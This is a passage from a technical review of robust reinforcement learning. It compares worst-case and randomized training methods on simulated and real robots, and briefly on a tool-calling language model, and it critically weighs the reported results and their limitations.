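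so the agent trains more on the simulators in which it does badly. The number β rises until the weights reach a fixed KL distance from the original ones. The other adversary tilts each next-state distribution towards low values, as in the formula for KL sets, with a neural network predicting how steep the tilt should be.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a cable. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test doubled both limits and the range of random forces. They compared RAPO with PPO, the ordinary baseline, and with EPOpt, which trains mainly on the worst outcomes across a range of models.

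| Method | Crashes in the harder test | Tracking error in the harder test (cm) | Tracking error in the training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO gives up almost nothing in the training range and has by far the smallest error outside it. The errors leave out runs that crashed, which flatters the other methods. The crash rates are weaker evidence, because they come from 20 runs per method. A method with a true crash rate of 12% would get through 20 runs without a crash about 8% of the time. (Rates of 12% and 16% are also impossible with exactly 20 runs, so the paper's account of the count must be incomplete.)

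### Shifts beyond the training range

Worst-case training often has only a small advantage, possibly because the tests go beyond the models the agent trained against, where even the exact theory gives no guarantees. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out that robust methods require the designer to choose an uncertainty set in advance, which assumes some knowledge of how the environment will change.

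The halving of the robust methods' lead in RobustRLlib fits this explanation. So does the fall of two of the strongest robust policies to below half their nominal scores when dynamics, delays and noise changed together. But the lead may also have shrunk because a robot that has fallen over earns about the same whichever algorithm trained it, so differences between methods tend to shrink once most of them fail. Matching the training and test ranges also isn't enough to give worst-case training a clear win. In RRLS, M2TD3 trained on exactly the ranges that the test covered, and its lead over domain randomization was still smaller than the spread of the results.

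Some changes fall outside the set because no set of transition probabilities can fully describe them. A delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) reduced the hopping robot's score by about two-thirds. With a delay, the next state depends on a command the agent sent earlier. Unless the state includes that command, the delay acts like a missing state variable. Changes in what the agent sees are another example. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that a robot controller that works from camera images kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity they tested, but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

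Other people's reactions to the agent are harder to handle. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, argue that fixed ambiguity sets cannot capture disturbances that depend on the policy, such as drivers who block an aggressive merge. This claim is too strong in theory, because the adversary in a robust MDP picks its model after seeing the policy, so a set that contains both blocking and yielding covers both reactions. But a small ball around average traffic may give blocking far too little probability, while a ball large enough to include it may also include many things that drivers never do.

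### An adversary with few models to choose from

Many deep methods can only choose among the simulator settings that they have sampled. Kim and Sreenath argue that these methods can miss the worst model, because it may lie between two samples. They tested a version of RAPO that samples its simulators uniformly instead of favouring the difficult ones. Training used a simulated walker with masses, inertias, frictions and motor strengths between 0.8 and 1.2 times their nominal values, and testing widened the range to between 0.5 and 1.5 times. The uniform version did about as well as the full method between 0.9 and 1.1 but lost more return outside that range.

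So it matters which models the agent trains on most. The test doesn't show that blind spots are the reason, since both versions use the same simulators and differ only in the weights. RAPO's KL formulation doesn't remove the blind spots either, because a KL ball adds no new transitions to the nominal model, which here is a mixture of the sampled simulators. A mixture of a light robot and a heavy one is sometimes light and sometimes heavy, and need not move like a robot of medium weight. Using more simulators makes the blind spots smaller, and Kim and Sreenath show that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K simulators.

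### An inaccurate worst case

Deep methods only approximate the adversary's best reply. Wang and Zhang also warn that repeatedly computing the worst case takes a lot of computation and that the contest between agent and adversary can make training unstable. RARL's results are consistent with that. On the walking task in RRLS, its training stabilized only near the end of the five million steps. On three of the five tasks, its average return was below that of TD3, which had no adversary.

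In another test that bears more directly on accuracy, Kim and Sreenath removed the network that predicts the tilt and instead computed the tilt by a numerical search with a limited number of iterations. The resulting policies were less robust, which they attribute to the unfinished search. That explanation is not entirely convincing. If the search halves its interval each time, 20 iterations reduce the error about a millionfold, and the full method also runs such a search after the network makes its prediction. The difference in robustness may come from something other than accuracy, such as the way the network smooths the tilt across states.

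A poor adversary is therefore probably part of the problem, but these experiments don't measure how much it contributes. One could measure this by freezing an agent, searching for its worst model much harder than during training, and seeing how far the return falls.

### Pessimism from rectangularity

A real robot's torso does not change weight from step to step, so training against a rectangular adversary, which can choose new parameters at every step, might produce needlessly cautious policies. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge this risk for methods such as M2TD3, which are tested with fixed parameters.

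The quadrotor results suggest that rectangularity is not the only thing that makes trained agents cautious. EPOpt scores a model by whole runs, so an adversary can't change the physics from step to step. But it had the largest tracking error in the training range, at 9.1 cm, compared with 8.4 cm for RARL, whose adversary acts at every step. Focusing on bad outcomes can apparently reduce precision even when each bad outcome comes from a single consistent model.

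A proper test would involve training the same agent twice, once against an adversary that must keep one mass for the whole run and once against an adversary that can change the mass at every step. The main results of these studies do not include this comparison, so it is still unclear how much of the loss in average return comes from rectangularity and how much from the worst-case objective itself.

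Randomization can also make agents too cautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may choose actions that are safe in all of them, and so move slowly or imprecisely on the nominal robot. The policy can also learn the wrong behavior from random combinations of parameters that could never occur together.

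### A radius that fits the test

A robust method can look better than it is if someone picks its radius after seeing the test. RRLS gives an idea of how much such information might help. Domain randomization and M2TD3 were both trained on the exact ranges of the test grid, while TD3 was trained only on the nominal model, so their lead over TD3 includes the benefit of having the test ranges in advance. Comparing domain randomization with M2TD3 is fairer, because both were trained with this information.

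In RobustRLlib, domain randomization had no such advantage on the walking, running and hopping tasks. It trained with changes of up to 10% but was tested with changes of up to 40%, which makes its good results there more impressive. Some other methods use different settings for different tasks. The RFQI radius is 0.5 for the hopping robot and a door-opening task but 0.3 elsewhere, and RARL uses 5 newtons for the walker and 10 for a maze. These differences don't by themselves show that anyone tuned the settings on the test shifts, since different tasks may well need different settings. RFQI also keeps the best policy from its training run, whereas most other methods have to use their last one. Whether this helps depends on which environment is used to compare the policies.

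A stricter test would use data from the real system to choose the radius of the uncertainty set before anyone sees the test results, as Iyengar does with confidence regions.

### Gains that no theorem covers

Several of these results support using robust objectives in practice, whether or not a theorem applies. In RRLS, M2TD3 beat TD3 on both average and worst-case return, although it optimizes only worst-case return. RAPO kept most of its return when the walker's parameters were well outside the training range. Its KL budget cannot explain this, because all its simulators lay inside that range. In RobustRLlib, the version of ATLA that did best against disturbed actions had trained against false observations, so robustness to one kind of disturbance can carry over to another.

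Robust training can also help an agent stay within safety limits that the return doesn't measure. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer, with a limit on how much each run could strain its joints. They compared PPO with domain randomization to SPiDR, which adds a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes. Under conditions outside the training range, both opened the drawer in 99.6% of runs, but SPiDR stayed within the strain limit in 84% of runs and PPO with domain randomization in none.

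Randomization has also helped language models. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with and without random disturbances in training. The disturbances reduced the model's losses from runtime errors by 8.4 percentage points, or about 27%, even though training had contained no such errors. The paper attributes this to more persistent retrying. The failure counts partly support that explanation. Failures in which the model made no call fell from about 380 to 240, while wrong calls rose from about 428 to 462. Because the training used no adversary or ambiguity set, the result is evidence for varied training data rather than for worst-case optimization.

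### Tests on real robots

Tests in a changed simulator don't show how an agent performs in the real world, and experiments on hardware are much smaller. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) compared five learned controllers on a real four-legged robot. The paper's new controller stayed up in 18 of 20 sideways pulls of 80 to 100 newtons, while the robot's built-in controller stayed up in 5 and the other three in 7 to 11. The new controller also crossed a 30 cm obstacle in 17 of 20 attempts, and none of the others ever crossed it. On a flight of smooth stairs, the new and built-in controllers both completed all 85 steps. The differences in the pulling and obstacle tests are large, but the controllers differ in many ways at once, so the results don't show what a worst-case objective would add.

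Hardware measurements can at least show which simulated changes are realistic. Chen, Hu and colleagues measured a delay of 83 milliseconds and a command error of 0.020 radians on the real robot with their camera-based controller. Both were at the second of the four levels in their tests, so the two higher levels were harsher than the conditions the robot had met. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends making such measurements before training when a task demands precision, and randomizing only what remains uncertain.
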